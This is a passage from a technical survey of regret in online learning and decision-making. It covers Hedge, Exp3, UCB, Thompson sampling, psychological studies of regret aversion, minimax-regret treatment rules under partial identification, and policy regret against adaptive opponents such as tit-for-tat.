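| 3 | 1/4, 1 | 1/5, 4/5 | 0, 1 | 4/5 |

The agent's expected loss is 1/2 + 1/3 + 4/5, or about 1.63. The second action, the better of the two, loses 1, so expected regret is about 0.63. The third round adds the most loss because the agent had already moved most of its probability to the second action, which lost that round. An agent that tossed a fair coin every time would have lost 1.5 on average, but it would never learn, so its regret would grow in proportion to T if one action kept doing better.

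The proof that Hedge has low regret follows the sum of the weights, W. In the example W starts at 2 and ends at 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. Two facts about W are enough:

- W can never be smaller than the weight of the best action. That action lost 1 in total, so its final weight is 1/2.
- W shrinks quickly when the agent's expected loss is high. In the example, each round multiplies W by one minus half the expected loss, so 2 × 3/4 × 5/6 × 3/5 = 3/4.

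If the agent lost far more than the best action, W would have to fall below that action's weight, which is impossible. To turn this into a bound, write the factor in step 4 as e^(−η), where η is the *learning rate*. Let L be the agent's expected total loss and L* the total loss of the best action. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, shows that each round multiplies W by at most e^(−η × expected loss + η²/8). Since W starts at N,

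e^(−ηL*) ≤ W ≤ N · e^(−ηL + η²T/8).

Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A small η makes the first term large, because the agent is slow to abandon bad actions. A large η makes the second term large, because the agent overreacts to a few rounds. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives

R(T) ≤ √((T ln N)/2)

for expected regret. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 107, or roughly 0.01 per round. The learning rate is then about 0.043, so each unit of loss reduces a weight by only about 4%. The number of actions matters surprisingly little, since a million actions would raise the bound only to about 263.

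This learning rate depends on T, which the agent may not know. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) describes a remedy called the *doubling trick*. The agent divides time into periods that double in length (1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on) and restarts Hedge in each period with the right learning rate for its length.

No other algorithm can guarantee much lower regret than Hedge. Suppose that a fair coin decides whether each action's loss is 0 or 1, separately in every round. Any agent then loses T/2 on average, but with 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the luckiest action loses about 77 less on average. This gap is the agent's expected regret, and its ratio to Hedge's bound approaches 1 as N and T grow. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, prove that Hedge's worst-case regret matches its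 bound of √((T ln N)/2), and that freely varying the learning rate over time can reduce this by at most a third.

### Seeing only the loss of the chosen action

An advertiser who shows a visitor one advertisement does not find out whether the visitor would have clicked on another. This is *bandit feedback*, in which the agent sees only the result of the action it took. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and researchers often call the actions "arms".

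Under bandit feedback, an agent that relies on the results so far can settle permanently on the worse option. Suppose one treatment succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, and the agent tries each once, then always chooses the one with the better average. There is a 20% chance that the better treatment fails on its only trial and the worse one succeeds. The better treatment's average then stays at zero while the other's remains above zero, so the agent never goes back. This possibility alone adds about 0.02 to expected regret in every later round, so regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

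The agent therefore has to *explore*, sometimes taking an action that looks worse to learn about it. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes gathering information and earning reward as competing goals. In one of Seldin's exercises, each action's results follow a fixed distribution, and the agent may observe one action while playing another. Its regret can then stop growing. The difficulty therefore comes less from seeing only one result per round than from having to take an action to see its result.

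*Exp3*, an algorithm published by Peter Auer and colleagues in 2002, adapts Hedge to bandit feedback by estimating the missing losses. The estimate for the action the agent took is the observed loss divided by the probability of taking that action, and the estimate for every other action is zero. Suppose an action has a loss of 0.8 and the agent takes it with probability 1/4. The estimate is 3.2 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.8. The estimates are *unbiased*, meaning right on average, although each one may be far off. Exp3 then runs Hedge on the estimates as if they were the real losses.

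*Importance weighting* divides each observed loss by the probability of observing it, which corrects for how rarely the agent sees some losses. It fails when the agent can't see the loss of the action it took, and it can produce very large estimates when the probability is small. One precaution is to make the agent choose completely at random in a fixed share of the rounds. Orabona's first analysis does this and gets a regret bound that grows like T^(3/4), much faster than √T.

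A closer analysis shows that the precaution is unnecessary. Large estimates occur only for actions that the agent rarely takes, and the two effects cancel. In the proof, the term that measures the spread of the estimates is at most N per round, compared with at most 1 when the agent sees every loss. The resulting bound on Exp3's expected regret is

√(2NT ln N).

With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 680, compared with 107 for Hedge. Bandit feedback multiplies the bound by √10 (about 3.2). The remaining factor of 2 comes from the proof, because the estimates can exceed 1 and Hoeffding's lemma is then no longer useful.

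Other algorithms do better. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) proves that some algorithm keeps expected regret below √(2NT), or about 447 here. No algorithm can improve on the growth rate √(NT), because an adversary can make one action better than the rest by a margin too small for the agent to identify that action reliably. The margin is of order √(N/T), and the agent can try each action only about T/N times on average.

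### Optimism and Thompson sampling

Many environments are not hostile, and each action's payoffs may come from a fixed distribution. For example, a medical treatment's success rate may stay the same from patient to patient, even though individual results vary. With fixed distributions, the agent can estimate each action's average payoff and focus its exploration on the actions it is unsure about. The usual measure is *pseudo-regret*, which compares the agent's choices with always taking the action that has the highest average payoff. Each time the agent takes a worse action, pseudo-regret grows by that action's *gap* Δ, the difference between its average payoff and the highest one.

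The simplest approach is to try every action equally often and then commit to the one with the best average. With two actions, a gap of 0.1 between their means and 10,000 rounds, Seldin's formula gives about 1,840 rounds of exploration and a regret bound of about 112. But the formula depends on the size of the gap, which the agent usually doesn't know.

The *upper confidence bound* algorithm, or UCB, avoids this by following the principle of "optimism in the face of uncertainty". It rates each action by the highest average payoff that the evidence makes plausible and takes the action with the highest rating. In the version called UCB1, which Seldin analyses, the rating in round t of an action that the agent has tried n times is

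(average payoff so far) + √(3 ln t / 2n).

Suppose that after 1,000 rounds the agent has tried A 900 times, with an average of 0.60, and B 100 times, with an average of 0.45. The rating is about 0.71 for A and 0.77 for B, so the agent tries B again. If it had tried A 800 times and B 200 times with the same averages, A would have the higher rating, about 0.71 to 0.68.

If an action's high rating is accurate, the agent gains by taking it; otherwise, further trials shrink the second term until the rating falls below that of the best action. Seldin shows that once the agent has tried a worse action about 6 ln T / Δ² times, it will take that action again only if chance has made one of its estimates unusually misleading. The expected number of such rounds stays below a small constant, however long the agent plays.

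*Thompson sampling* uses randomness to explore. W. R. Thompson proposed it in 1933 for choosing between treatments in medical trials. The agent starts with a prior over each action's success rate and updates it after every result. In each round, it draws one possible success rate for each action from its current beliefs and takes the action with the highest draw. The probability that it takes an action therefore equals the probability that the action is the best one, given the evidence so far.

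For example, suppose A has succeeded in 6 of 10 trials and B in 1 of 2, and the agent started by treating all success rates as equally likely. The probability that B is better is 5/13, so the agent chooses B about 38% of the time. With ten times as many trials of each and the same success rates, it would choose B only about 20% of the time.

Thompson sampling attracted little attention for most of the twentieth century, partly because it had no theoretical guarantees. *Bandit algorithms for real-time data capture on large social medias* (2018) reports a 2012 proof by Emilie Kaufmann and colleagues that the method's pseudo-regret is optimal when every result is a success or a failure. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes applications to recommendations, route finding and choosing which products to offer.

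An agent with a trusted prior minimises Bayesian regret by maximising its expected total payoff, and Thompson sampling does not quite do this. With one round left, such an agent would take A, whose expected success rate is 0.58 against 0.50 for B. Thompson sampling would take B 38% of the time, although it could not use what it learned. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents Thompson sampling as an approximation for cases where the full calculation takes too much computation. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) points out that neither Thompson sampling nor UCB comes from standard methods of optimisation. Both methods have been proved to achieve low regret, but the proofs do not show what Thompson sampling is optimising.

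### Logarithmic and square-root growth

With stable payoffs, UCB1's pseudo-regret grows no faster than the logarithm of T. For two actions, the bound in Seldin is

6 ln T / Δ + 4.3Δ.

The table compares this with Exp3's bound, which holds whether or not the payoffs are stable. There are two actions, and the gap is 0.1.

| Rounds | UCB1 bound | Exp3 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 553 | 167 |
| 1,000,000 | 829 | 1,665 |
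| 100,000,000 | 1,106 | 16,651 |

Each hundredfold increase in the number of rounds adds about 276 to UCB1's regret bound and multiplies Exp3's by ten, but Exp3's bound is still smaller at 10,000 rounds. Both bounds are upper limits, so they do not show which algorithm would do better in a given environment.

Logarithmic growth is consistent with the proof that no algorithm can beat √(NT), because the two results treat the gap differently. UCB1's bound applies to one environment with a fixed gap as T increases, while the square-root limit allows an adversary to choose the environment after learning T. A large gap is easy for the agent to detect, and a tiny gap causes little regret even if the agent never detects it. With a gap of 0.01, for example, UCB1's bound after 10,000 rounds is over 5,500, but the agent cannot lose more than 100. The most harmful gap is between these extremes. For UCB1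 and similar methods, it is of order √(ln T / T), or about 0.03 for 10,000 rounds, and leads to regret of order √(T ln T).

Orabona cites a theorem that gives conditions under which regret must grow at least in proportion to ln T. It covers any strategy that, in every environment with success-or-failure results, uses the worse actions only rarely in the long run. This excludes an agent that always takes the same action, which would have no regret if that action happened to be the best but would do terribly in other environments.

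UCB's lower regret depends on the payoffs being stable. Its choices involve no randomness, so an adversary who knows the algorithm can predict them and force regret of T/2, as with any other predictable rule. Orabona proves that the regret of another algorithm, *Tsallis-INF*, grows with the square root of T against losses that an adversary fixed in advance, and logarithmically when payoffs are stable and one action is uniquely best. The algorithm does not need to be told which case it faces, but its guarantees have much larger constants than those in the table.

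### Worst-case, expected and Bayesian regret

A regret figure may be an average over the agent's random choices, over random payoffs, over possible environments, or over none of these.

| Measure | What it averages over | How it treats the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Regret in one run | Nothing | One environment, one sequence of results |
| Expected regret | The agent's random choices and any randomness in the payoffs | One environment |
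| Worst-case regret | The same as expected regret | The environment where expected regret is largest |
| Bayesian regret | The same as expected regret, and also the possible environments | All environments, weighted by a prior |

The bounds for Hedge and Exp3 limit worst-case regret, averaged over the agent's own random choices. They therefore need no assumptions about how likely different environments are, but regret in a single unlucky run can still exceed them.

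Suppose an agent has an expected regret of 10 in one environment and 500 in another. Its worst-case regret is 500. If the prior gives the first environment a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.01, its Bayesian regret is 14.9. That figure is a good guide to the agent's performance if the prior is accurate, but it is too low if the second environment is more common than the designer believed.

Suppose an adversary chooses the prior that is hardest for the agent, and the agent then chooses the best policy for that prior. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that the resulting Bayesian regret equals the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can guarantee. Researchers can therefore prove that a policy with low worst-case regret exists by showing that every prior has some policy with low Bayesian regret. Lattimore and Szepesvári used this method to obtain the bound of √(2NT). The proof doesn't construct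 the policy, and a policy that suits one prior may still do badly in the worst case.

When payoffs are random, regret also depends on whether the benchmark benefits from luck. In the coin-toss environment with 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, all the actions are equally good on average, so every agent has a pseudo-regret of zero, but its expected regret against the action that turns out best is about 77. Seldin considers the comparison with average payoffs more reasonable, because the other benchmark is the luckiest of ten attempts, while the agent has only one.

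### What low regret leaves open

An agent can have low external regret and still perform badly if the best single action is poor. Suppose that one action has a loss of 0 in odd rounds and 1 in even rounds, and a second action has the reverse. Repeating either action for 10,000 rounds gives a total loss of 5,000. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin every round also loses 5,000 on average, so its expected external regret is zero, even though an agent that followed the pattern would lose nothing.

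Orabona acknowledges that a single action is not clearly the right benchmark when payoffs can change in any way. One remedy is to have Hedge choose among rules, such as "alternate, starting with the first action", instead of actions. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound against the best rule is about 186. *Exp4*, a version of Exp3, does the same under bandit feedback. With 10 actions and the same numbers of rules and rounds, its bound is about 1,175. In both cases, the designer must think of a good rule in advance.

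Low regret in an experiment is also weaker evidence than a proof. Orabona warns that a fixed dataset is not an adversary and gives the example of Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks that was later found to fail on certain sequences of losses. Tests that measure the regret of language models have the same limit, since an agent that does well on the test sequences may do badly on others.

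Finally, an agent can cause a disaster and still have low regret per round. A single loss of 50 adds only 0.005 to the average over 10,000 rounds. The bounds above assume that no loss exceeds 1, but this only sets the units, so a loss of 1 can stand for a disaster. Hedge's bound of 107 would then allow the agent to cause up to 107 more disasters, on average, than the best single action would have.

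Better algorithms can reduce this problem when the designer knows which actions are dangerous. Orabona considers a cautious option whose losses always lie between −0.1 and 0.1 and a risky one whose losses lie between −100 and 100, where a negative loss is a gain. The standard bound depends on the largest possible loss, so over 10,000 rounds it allows a regret of about 11,800 against either option. An algorithm that accounts for the two ranges reduces the bound against the cautious option to about 60. But this bound is on expected regret, so if the cautious option would have lost nothing, it still allows a 60% chance that the agent takes the risky option once and loses 100.

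## Whether regret aversion helps an agent learn

Hedge, UCB and Thompson sampling keep regret low without being regret averse. Some researchers think that an aversion to regret would make an agent a better learner. The case for this view has three steps:

1. The payoffs of the actions an agent did not take carry information about which action is best.
2. An agent that dislikes regret pays attention to those payoffs, because regret is the gap between them and its own payoff.
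3. So an agent that dislikes regret learns faster than one that does not.

"Dislikes regret" can refer to two feelings. O'Connor, McCormack and Feeney (2014), in *Do Children Who Experience Regret Make Better Decisions?*, distinguish experienced regret, which follows a poor choice and may change the next one, from anticipated regret, which a person tries to avoid when choosing. An agent can use minimax regret, which involves neither feeling, to decide how much to trust its data.

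### What forgone payoffs are worth

Forgone payoffs are often valuable. They are the reason Hedge, which sees them, has a much lower regret bound than Exp3, which does not.

Dix and Kefalidou (2021), in *Regret from cognition to code*, argue that regret evolved because it directs attention to moments when a small change in behaviour would have made a large difference. They tested the idea on a program that plays a simplified version of the card game Pontoon, in which a win scores 10 and a loss −10. The basic program keeps a weight for each action in each situation and, after a game, adds the score to the weight of the action it took. A second version has a "regret module" that first calculates what the best action would have scored and adjusts the score according to the difference.

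In a typical run of 10,000 games, the basic program got 90.8% of the way from the worst possible strategy to the best, and the program with regret got 95.3%. Across the settings tested, adding regret cut the number of games needed to reach a given standard by a factor of roughly 3 to 10.

Regret probably helps in this game because it separates bad decisions from bad luck. Even the best strategy wins only about a third of the time, so the basic program often lowers the weight of a good action because of bad cards. Regret is 0 if both actions would have lost and 20 if the other action would have won.

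However, the program with regret also used more information than the basic program. The dealer turns over the extra cards whether or not the player asks for them, so the regret module can calculate exactly what the other action would have scored. The basic program ignores this information. A fairer comparison would be with a program that has no regret term but updates the weights of both actions after every game, as Hedge does. The experiment shows that knowing the forgone payoffs is useful, but not that an agent has to dislike regret to use them.

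Forgone payoffs can also mislead. Suppose that exercising reduces today's enjoyment by 2 but adds 0.5 to the payoff of every later day. Exercise is worthwhile if more than four days remain, but someone who compares today's payoff with the forgone one sees only the loss of 2. *You don't want to know what you're missing* (2010) reports that information about forgone rewards made people more likely to choose short-term options over better long-term ones in tasks of this kind. The results fitted a single learning process that combined experienced and forgone rewards, so no separate emotional system was needed to explain them.

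An agent can also choose badly if it considers how often regret occurs instead of how large it is. Suppose a safe option always pays 10, and a risky one pays 12 on 80% of draws and nothing on the rest. Choosing the risky option causes regret only 20% of the time, but its average payoff is 9.6. In *Regret in Experience-Based Decisions*, 52 participants chose repeatedly between a safer option and a riskier one that did better on 80% of draws, seeing both results each time. They strongly preferred the riskier option when the two had equal average payoffs and neither could lose money. The preference weakened when the safer option had the higher average, so the participants were not responding only to how often regret occurred.

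### Regret about results nobody saw

An agent that chooses repeatedly often sees only the reward from the option it chose and has to imagine what the others would have given. Petrova, Gross and Gerstenberg (2025), in *Learning From ‘What Might Have Been’*, studied how imagining these rewards affects learning. In their online experiment, 176 people each made 60 picks from three fruit trees. The trees gave ripe fruit, worth one point, with probabilities 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. Participants did not know these probabilities and saw only the fruit from the tree they picked. One group rated how much they regretted their choice after every rotten fruit in the first 30 picks, a second group did so in the last 30, and a control group never did.

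Each participant's score was the sum of the success probabilities of the trees they picked, which removes the luck of individual fruits. Always picking the best tree would score 42, and picking at random would score 28 on average. The early group scored 1.62 points lower than the control group (95% interval: 0.32 to 2.90 lower), or about 12% of the gap between random and perfect play. Petrova and colleagues had predicted that thinking about regret later would help, but the late group scored 0.69 points lower than the control group, with an interval from 2.12 lower to 0.72 higher.

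The experiment gives reasonable evidence that early questions about regret did harm, but weaker evidence that their timing was the reason. The questions could affect all 60 picks in the early group but only the last 30 in the late group, and the intervals for the two groups overlap widely. The control group answered no questions, so the interruptions themselves may have caused some of the harm.

Petrova and colleagues explain the result with models of a learner that chooses by Thompson sampling and also updates its beliefs about the trees it did not pick. For each tree the learner keeps a count of ripe fruit and a count of rotten fruit, both starting at 1. Its estimate of the tree's success rate is the ripe count divided by the total. A real fruit adds 1 to the relevant count. After a rotten fruit, the learner also imagines what each of the other trees would have given and adds w to the matching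 count. If w is 0.5, an imagined fruit counts half as much as a real one. There are two versions:

- In the "grass-is-greener" model, the learner always imagines that the other trees would have given ripe fruit.
- In the "counterfactual sampling" model, it draws the imagined fruit at random, using its current estimate for that tree.

The grass-is-greener learner can raise its estimate of a bad tree without picking it again. Suppose it has picked the worst tree five times and got one ripe fruit. Both counts start at 1, so the tree now has a ripe count of 2 and a rotten count of 5, and its estimated chance of giving ripe fruit is 2/7, or about 0.29. The learner then picks the best tree 20 times and gets six rotten fruits. With w = 0.5, each rotten fruit adds 0.5 to the worst tree's ripe count, which rises to 5, and the estimate rises to 0.5. In simulations, this learner did worse than one that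 imagined nothing, whatever the value of w.

Counterfactual sampling adds noise to the learner's estimates but does not shift them on average. Using it early lowered performance, although using it late with w = 0.5 sometimes worked slightly better than imagining nothing. Petrova and colleagues attribute this improvement to more robust estimates, but the imagined fruits only reflect what the learner already believed. Another possible explanation is that they narrow the learner's beliefs, which reduces Thompson sampling's wasteful exploration in the last few rounds.

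When Petrova and colleagues fitted the grass-is-greener model to people's choices, w averaged 0.57 in the early group and 0.31 in the late group. People with a higher w tended to report more intense regret (a correlation of 0.24) and to pick worse trees (−0.39). Both models fitted the choices better than one without imagined fruit, but the data were not enough to tell the two apart. People reported about 14 points more regret on a 100-point scale after picking the worst tree than after picking the best. They could apparently sense which choices were poor, but regretting them did not improve their scores.

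Experienced regret can mislead even when people know what they missed. In *Once bitten, twice shy* (2015), participants played two rounds of blackjack. After feedback that made them regret a good decision in the first round, almost half chose a worse one in the second. In a further study, regret from blackjack affected choices in a different game. Switching after one bad result makes sense if the same choice always leads to the same result, but in blackjack a good decision often loses. However, Dix and Kefalidou cite developmental research in which experiencing regret improved children's decisions.

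### Avoiding regret by avoiding information

People can also avoid regret by not finding out what they missed. Reb and Connolly (2009), in *Myopic Regret Avoidance*, had students choose repeatedly among three options with uncertain payoffs. After seeing the result of their choice, the students could look at the results of the other two options for free.

In some groups, the instructions or a word puzzle reminded students of *outcome regret*, which is regret over getting less than another option would have paid. In others, the puzzle reminded them of *self-blame regret*, which is regret over making a careless or unjustified decision. The table shows how often students refused the free information.

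| Experiment | Outcome regret | Self-blame regret | No reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 students, odds unknown | 17.7% | – | 7.7% |
| 79 students, odds unknown | – | 11.6% | 18.2% |
| 77 students, odds unknown | 27.1% | 10.7% | – |
| 104 students, odds known | 17.2% | 28.4% | – |

When students didn't know the odds, seeing the extra results could improve their later choices. Reminders of outcome regret made them refuse these results more often, while reminders of self-blame made them refuse less often. In the last experiment the students already knew the odds, so they could learn nothing from the extra results, and the pattern reversed. Reb and Connolly suggest that people who fear blaming themselves seek information when that is the responsible thing to do, but otherwise protect themselves from it.

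Refusing information was associated with slower learning. In the first experiment, students without a reminder chose the best option 43% of the time in the first ten rounds and 73% in the last ten. Among students reminded of outcome regret, the figure rose only from 51% to 63%. In the third experiment, the self-blame group chose the best option 47% of the time in the second half, compared with 41% for the outcome regret group.

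The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. Many of the statistical tests treat every choice as independent, although each student made 20 or 50 of them. In the first experiment, a single student accounted for 19 of the 46 refusals in the group without a reminder. Most students accepted the information most of the time, even after a reminder of outcome regret.

In regret theory, a person's utility depends partly on how the chosen option compares with the rejected one, so it can make sense to refuse to find out what the rejected option would have paid. Suppose it is equally likely to have paid 10 more or 10 less than the chosen option. If regret at learning that it paid more lowers utility by 3, and relief at learning that it paid less raises utility by 1, looking lowers utility by 1 on average. If the information would raise the payoff by 0.1 in every later round, looking is worthwhile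 while more than ten rounds remain. A regret-averse person who plans ahead would therefore look early on and stop near the end. One who considers only the current round would never look, so the failure to learn comes from combining regret aversion with short-sightedness.

Under bandit feedback, avoiding information means not exploring. Petrova and colleagues cite several studies in which people gave up exploration to limit future regret.

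Anticipated regret may also have benefits. *Can anticipated regret promote rationality?* (2025) describes it as prompting people to evaluate their options carefully, with effects that depend on the task and on time pressure. In *Different Attentional Patterns for Regret and Disappointment*, an eye-tracking study, participants choosing between lotteries took an average of 5.72 seconds when they expected to see both results and 5.25 seconds when they expected to see only the result of their chosen lottery. They also relied more on anticipated regret when the lotteries had similar expected payoffs. The extra time may improve a single decision, but it does not show that people learn more over many decisions.

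### Reading data of unknown quality

An agent without a trusted prior also has to decide what to believe when it doesn't know how reliable its data are. In *Learning Against Nature*, Che, Li and Luo (2026) study how it could use minimax regret to do this. The agent wants to know which of two equally likely states is true. It receives signals that each point to the true state with probability r. The agent knows only that r is the same for every signal and lies between 1/2, where the signals are pure noise, and 1, where they are always correct.

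The benchmark is an "oracle" that sees the same signals and knows r. The agent's regret is the squared difference between its belief and the oracle's. This equals the expected payoff the agent loses under a standard scoring rule that rewards accurate beliefs.

A maximin agent would ignore the signals. Its worst case is r = 1/2, where any belief other than 1/2 only adds error, so it keeps its belief at 1/2 whatever it sees.

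Minimax regret gives a different answer. Suppose the agent sees one signal pointing to state 1. The oracle's belief in state 1 is now r. If the agent's belief is a, its regret is (r − a)², which is largest at one of the two extreme values of r:

- If r = 1, regret is (1 − a)².
- If r = 1/2, regret is (a − 1/2)².

Raising a reduces the first regret and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This happens when 1 − a = a − 1/2, so a = 3/4. The largest regret is then 1/16. It would be 1/4 if the agent either ignored the signal or trusted it completely.

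An agent that considered every value of r between 1/2 and 1 equally likely would also have a belief of 3/4 after one signal. The two approaches differ once there are more signals. After two signals that both point to state 1, that agent's belief would be 7/8, while Che and colleagues' solution gives about 0.79.

More signals reduce worst-case regret, but never to zero. An adversary that knows the number of signals, n, can choose a reliability r so close to 1/2 that the agent cannot tell whether the signals are informative. In large samples, the worst case is a mixture of pure noise and a reliability of about 1/2 + 0.8/√n, which is only 0.508 for 10,000 signals. If r were much higher, the agent would learn the state. If r were much closer to 1/2, even the oracle would learn almost nothing, so the agent could match it by keeping its original belief.

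Real sources do not usually become less reliable as the agent collects more data. If r is fixed at any value above 1/2, the agent eventually learns the true state. Its mean squared error falls like e^(−C√n), where C is about 3.2(2r − 1), while the oracle's error falls at least exponentially in n. Ignoring constant factors, if both errors have fallen to 0.1, four times as much data would reduce the agent's error to about 0.01 and the oracle's to about 0.0001. Che and colleagues call this gap the price of robustness.

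The agent can overreact as well as underreact. If r is 0.6, the correct belief after one signal is 0.6, but the agent's is 0.75. With enough data the error reverses, and the agent will almost certainly be less confident than the oracle. It still allows for a very weak source, although the signals are much more consistent than such a source would produce.

Minimax regret's advantage over maximin depends on which sources the agent considers possible. Che and colleagues report that a maximin agent learns the truth in earlier work by Mira Frick and colleagues, because sources that are close to useless are ruled out in that model. A minimax-regret agent learns only if misleading sources are ruled out. If r could be anything from 0 to 1, a signal for state 1 would be just as likely to be evidence for state 0, and the minimax-regret agent's belief would also stay at 1/2.

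Minimax regret does not always favour rules that use data, even when no source is misleading. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples when a quantile is the object of interest* (2026) considers a planner who cares about a quantile of patients' outcomes, such as the median, instead of the average. In trials with both treated and untreated patients, every rule has the same worst-case regret, including rules that ignore the trial. If the planner already knows the quantile for untreated patients and has data only on treated ones, rules that use the data still never do better.

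### When no amount of data settles the question

In the signal problem, more data from an informative source eventually reveal the state. In other problems, some uncertainty remains however much data the agent collects. Suppose a hospital wants to know the success rates of treatments A and B, but some patients don't respond to its survey. For A, 40% of patients report success, 40% report failure and 20% don't respond, so the true success rate could be anything from 40% to 60%. For B, 20% report success, 10% report failure and 70% don't respond, so the rate could be anything from 20% to 90%. If the hospital doesn't know why patients don't respond, studying a larger group with the same response rates won't narrow either range. Econometricians call such success rates *partially identified*.

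Under maximin, the hospital gives everyone A, because A's lowest possible success rate is 0.4 and B's is 0.2. Under minimax regret, it compares how far each choice could fall short of the better treatment. Giving everyone A could fall short by 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and giving everyone B could fall short by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so if the hospital must choose one treatment for everyone, it chooses B.

If it can divide the patients, it can do better. Suppose a share b receives B. The largest possible regret is

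- 0.5(1 − b) if B is the better treatment, and
- 0.4b if A is the better treatment.

The two are equal when b = 5/9, and the largest regret is then about 0.22. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* gives the general formula and compares the split to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. The comparison fits less well for an agent that makes a single choice. If the agent picks B with probability 5/9, its largest expected regret is also about 0.22, but it still gets only one treatment and could lose 0.4 or 0.5.

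The hospital's data may also be noisy. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, consider a government that may adopt a policy other countries have tried. In a simple version with one other country, the government has an estimate, with standard error σ, of the policy's effect there. It assumes the effect at home differs from this effect by at most K. More data from that country can reduce σ but not K.

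Montiel Olea and colleagues first prove that no rule can be rejected on the grounds that another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. This is true even of a rule that adopts the policy only when the estimate is negative, because the effect at home may have the opposite sign. Maximin narrows the choice, but it keeps the existing policy regardless of the data.

Minimax regret uses the estimate in a way that depends on K. If K is less than about 1.25σ, the only minimax regret rule is to adopt the policy when the estimate is positive. *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (2026) points out that this means ignoring small doubts about the data's relevance. If K is larger than 1.25σ, infinitely many rules are optimal. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that these rules must sometimes randomise or adopt the policy for only part of the population, at least if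 adoption never becomes less likely as the estimate rises.

More data can therefore make the government less decisive. As σ shrinks, K eventually exceeds 1.25σ, and following the sign of the estimate is no longer optimal. One explanation is that a noisy estimate already makes the decision partly random. Without that noise, the government has to randomise deliberately if it wants to hedge against the part of the effect it cannot learn.

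The optimal rules can lead to noticeably different decisions. In one example, σ is 3.9 and K is 18.75. Under one rule, the share of people who get the policy rises in a straight line, from nobody when the estimate is about −18.75 to everybody when it is about 18.75. Under another, the share follows a smooth curve that never reaches 0% or 100%. If the estimate is 20, everyone gets the policy under the first rule and about 92% of people get it under the second. Both rules have the same worst-case regret, but Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend the straight-line rule because it randomises over the narrowest range of estimates.

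Minimax regret can also lead a planner to ignore the data if they are a poor enough guide to the decision. In *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), the planner moves from following the data to randomising to ignoring the data as a study's validity becomes more doubtful.

These rules minimise the worst expected regret. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, minimise the worst expected squared regret instead, so the planner treats only part of the population however small K is. The share treated is e^(2at)/(1 + e^(2at)), where t is the estimate divided by its standard error. Here a is about 1.23 when K is zero and smaller when K is larger relative to σ. With t = 1, the planner treats about 92% of people if K is zero, but only 73% if K is large enough that a is 0.5. This stronger regret aversion makes the planner more cautious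 but does not help it learn the part of the effect that the data cannot reveal.

### Compared with what?

Forgone payoffs often carry information, but an agent that dislikes regret will not necessarily look for them or use them well, so the argument at the start of this section is only partly right. Experienced regret can help an agent that sees forgone payoffs and would otherwise ignore them. A designer can get the same benefit more directly by making the agent update its estimates for every action whose payoff it sees. When forgone payoffs are hidden, regret leads the agent to learn from its own guesses about them, which is most harmful early on, when the guesses are poor.

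Anticipated regret helps an agent learn if the agent wants to avoid deciding carelessly and looks far enough ahead to value information. An agent that wants only to avoid unfavourable comparisons has a reason to avoid information. Experience may also weaken regret aversion. In Zagonari's model in *Learning and dynamic choices under uncertainty*, people who face the same choice many times come to behave like expected-utility maximisers if unlucky events are more common than lucky ones.

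Minimax regret has the strongest case as an aid to learning, but mainly when it is compared with maximin and when the agent has no prior it trusts. It lets such an agent learn from a source that might be worthless, as long as the source is not misleading. An agent with an accurate prior over the source's reliability would form more accurate beliefs on average by updating that prior in the usual way, without considering regret.

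## Environments that respond to the agent

Customers, drivers, competitors and other AI agents adapt to what they have seen the agent do, unlike a noisy trial or an unreliable source. External regret does not account for these reactions, so an agent can have no external regret and still do very badly.

### No regret against tit-for-tat

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds against an opponent that uses *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move.

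| The agent's moves | The opponent's moves | The agent's payoff | Best single action against those moves | External regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Cooperate once, then defect 99 times | 104 | Defect, for 104 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | Cooperate 100 times | 300 | Defect, for 500 | 200 |

The agent that always defects has no external regret, because cooperating against the same recorded moves would have earned only 3. The agent that always cooperates earns almost three times as much as the defecting agent but has a regret of 200, because regret is calculated as if the opponent would have gone on cooperating while the agent defected 100 times.

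Learning algorithms make the same mistake, as de Farias and Megiddo explain in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*. Defecting earns 1 or 2 more than cooperating in any single round, so an algorithm that judges actions round by round learns to defect. It doesn't account for how its own cooperation affects the opponent's. They propose following each strategy for longer and longer stretches and judging it only by what it earned while in use. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, cooperating averages at least 2.7 per round, even if the opponent begins by retaliating, while defecting averages at most 1.4. An algorithm that compares these averages can learn to cooperate.

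### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define *policy regret*, which takes the environment's reactions into account. Let u_t(a_1, …, a_t) be the payoff in round t, which may depend on every action so far. In terms of payoffs, policy regret after T rounds is

max over a of Σ u_t(a, …, a) − Σ u_t(a_1, …, a_t).

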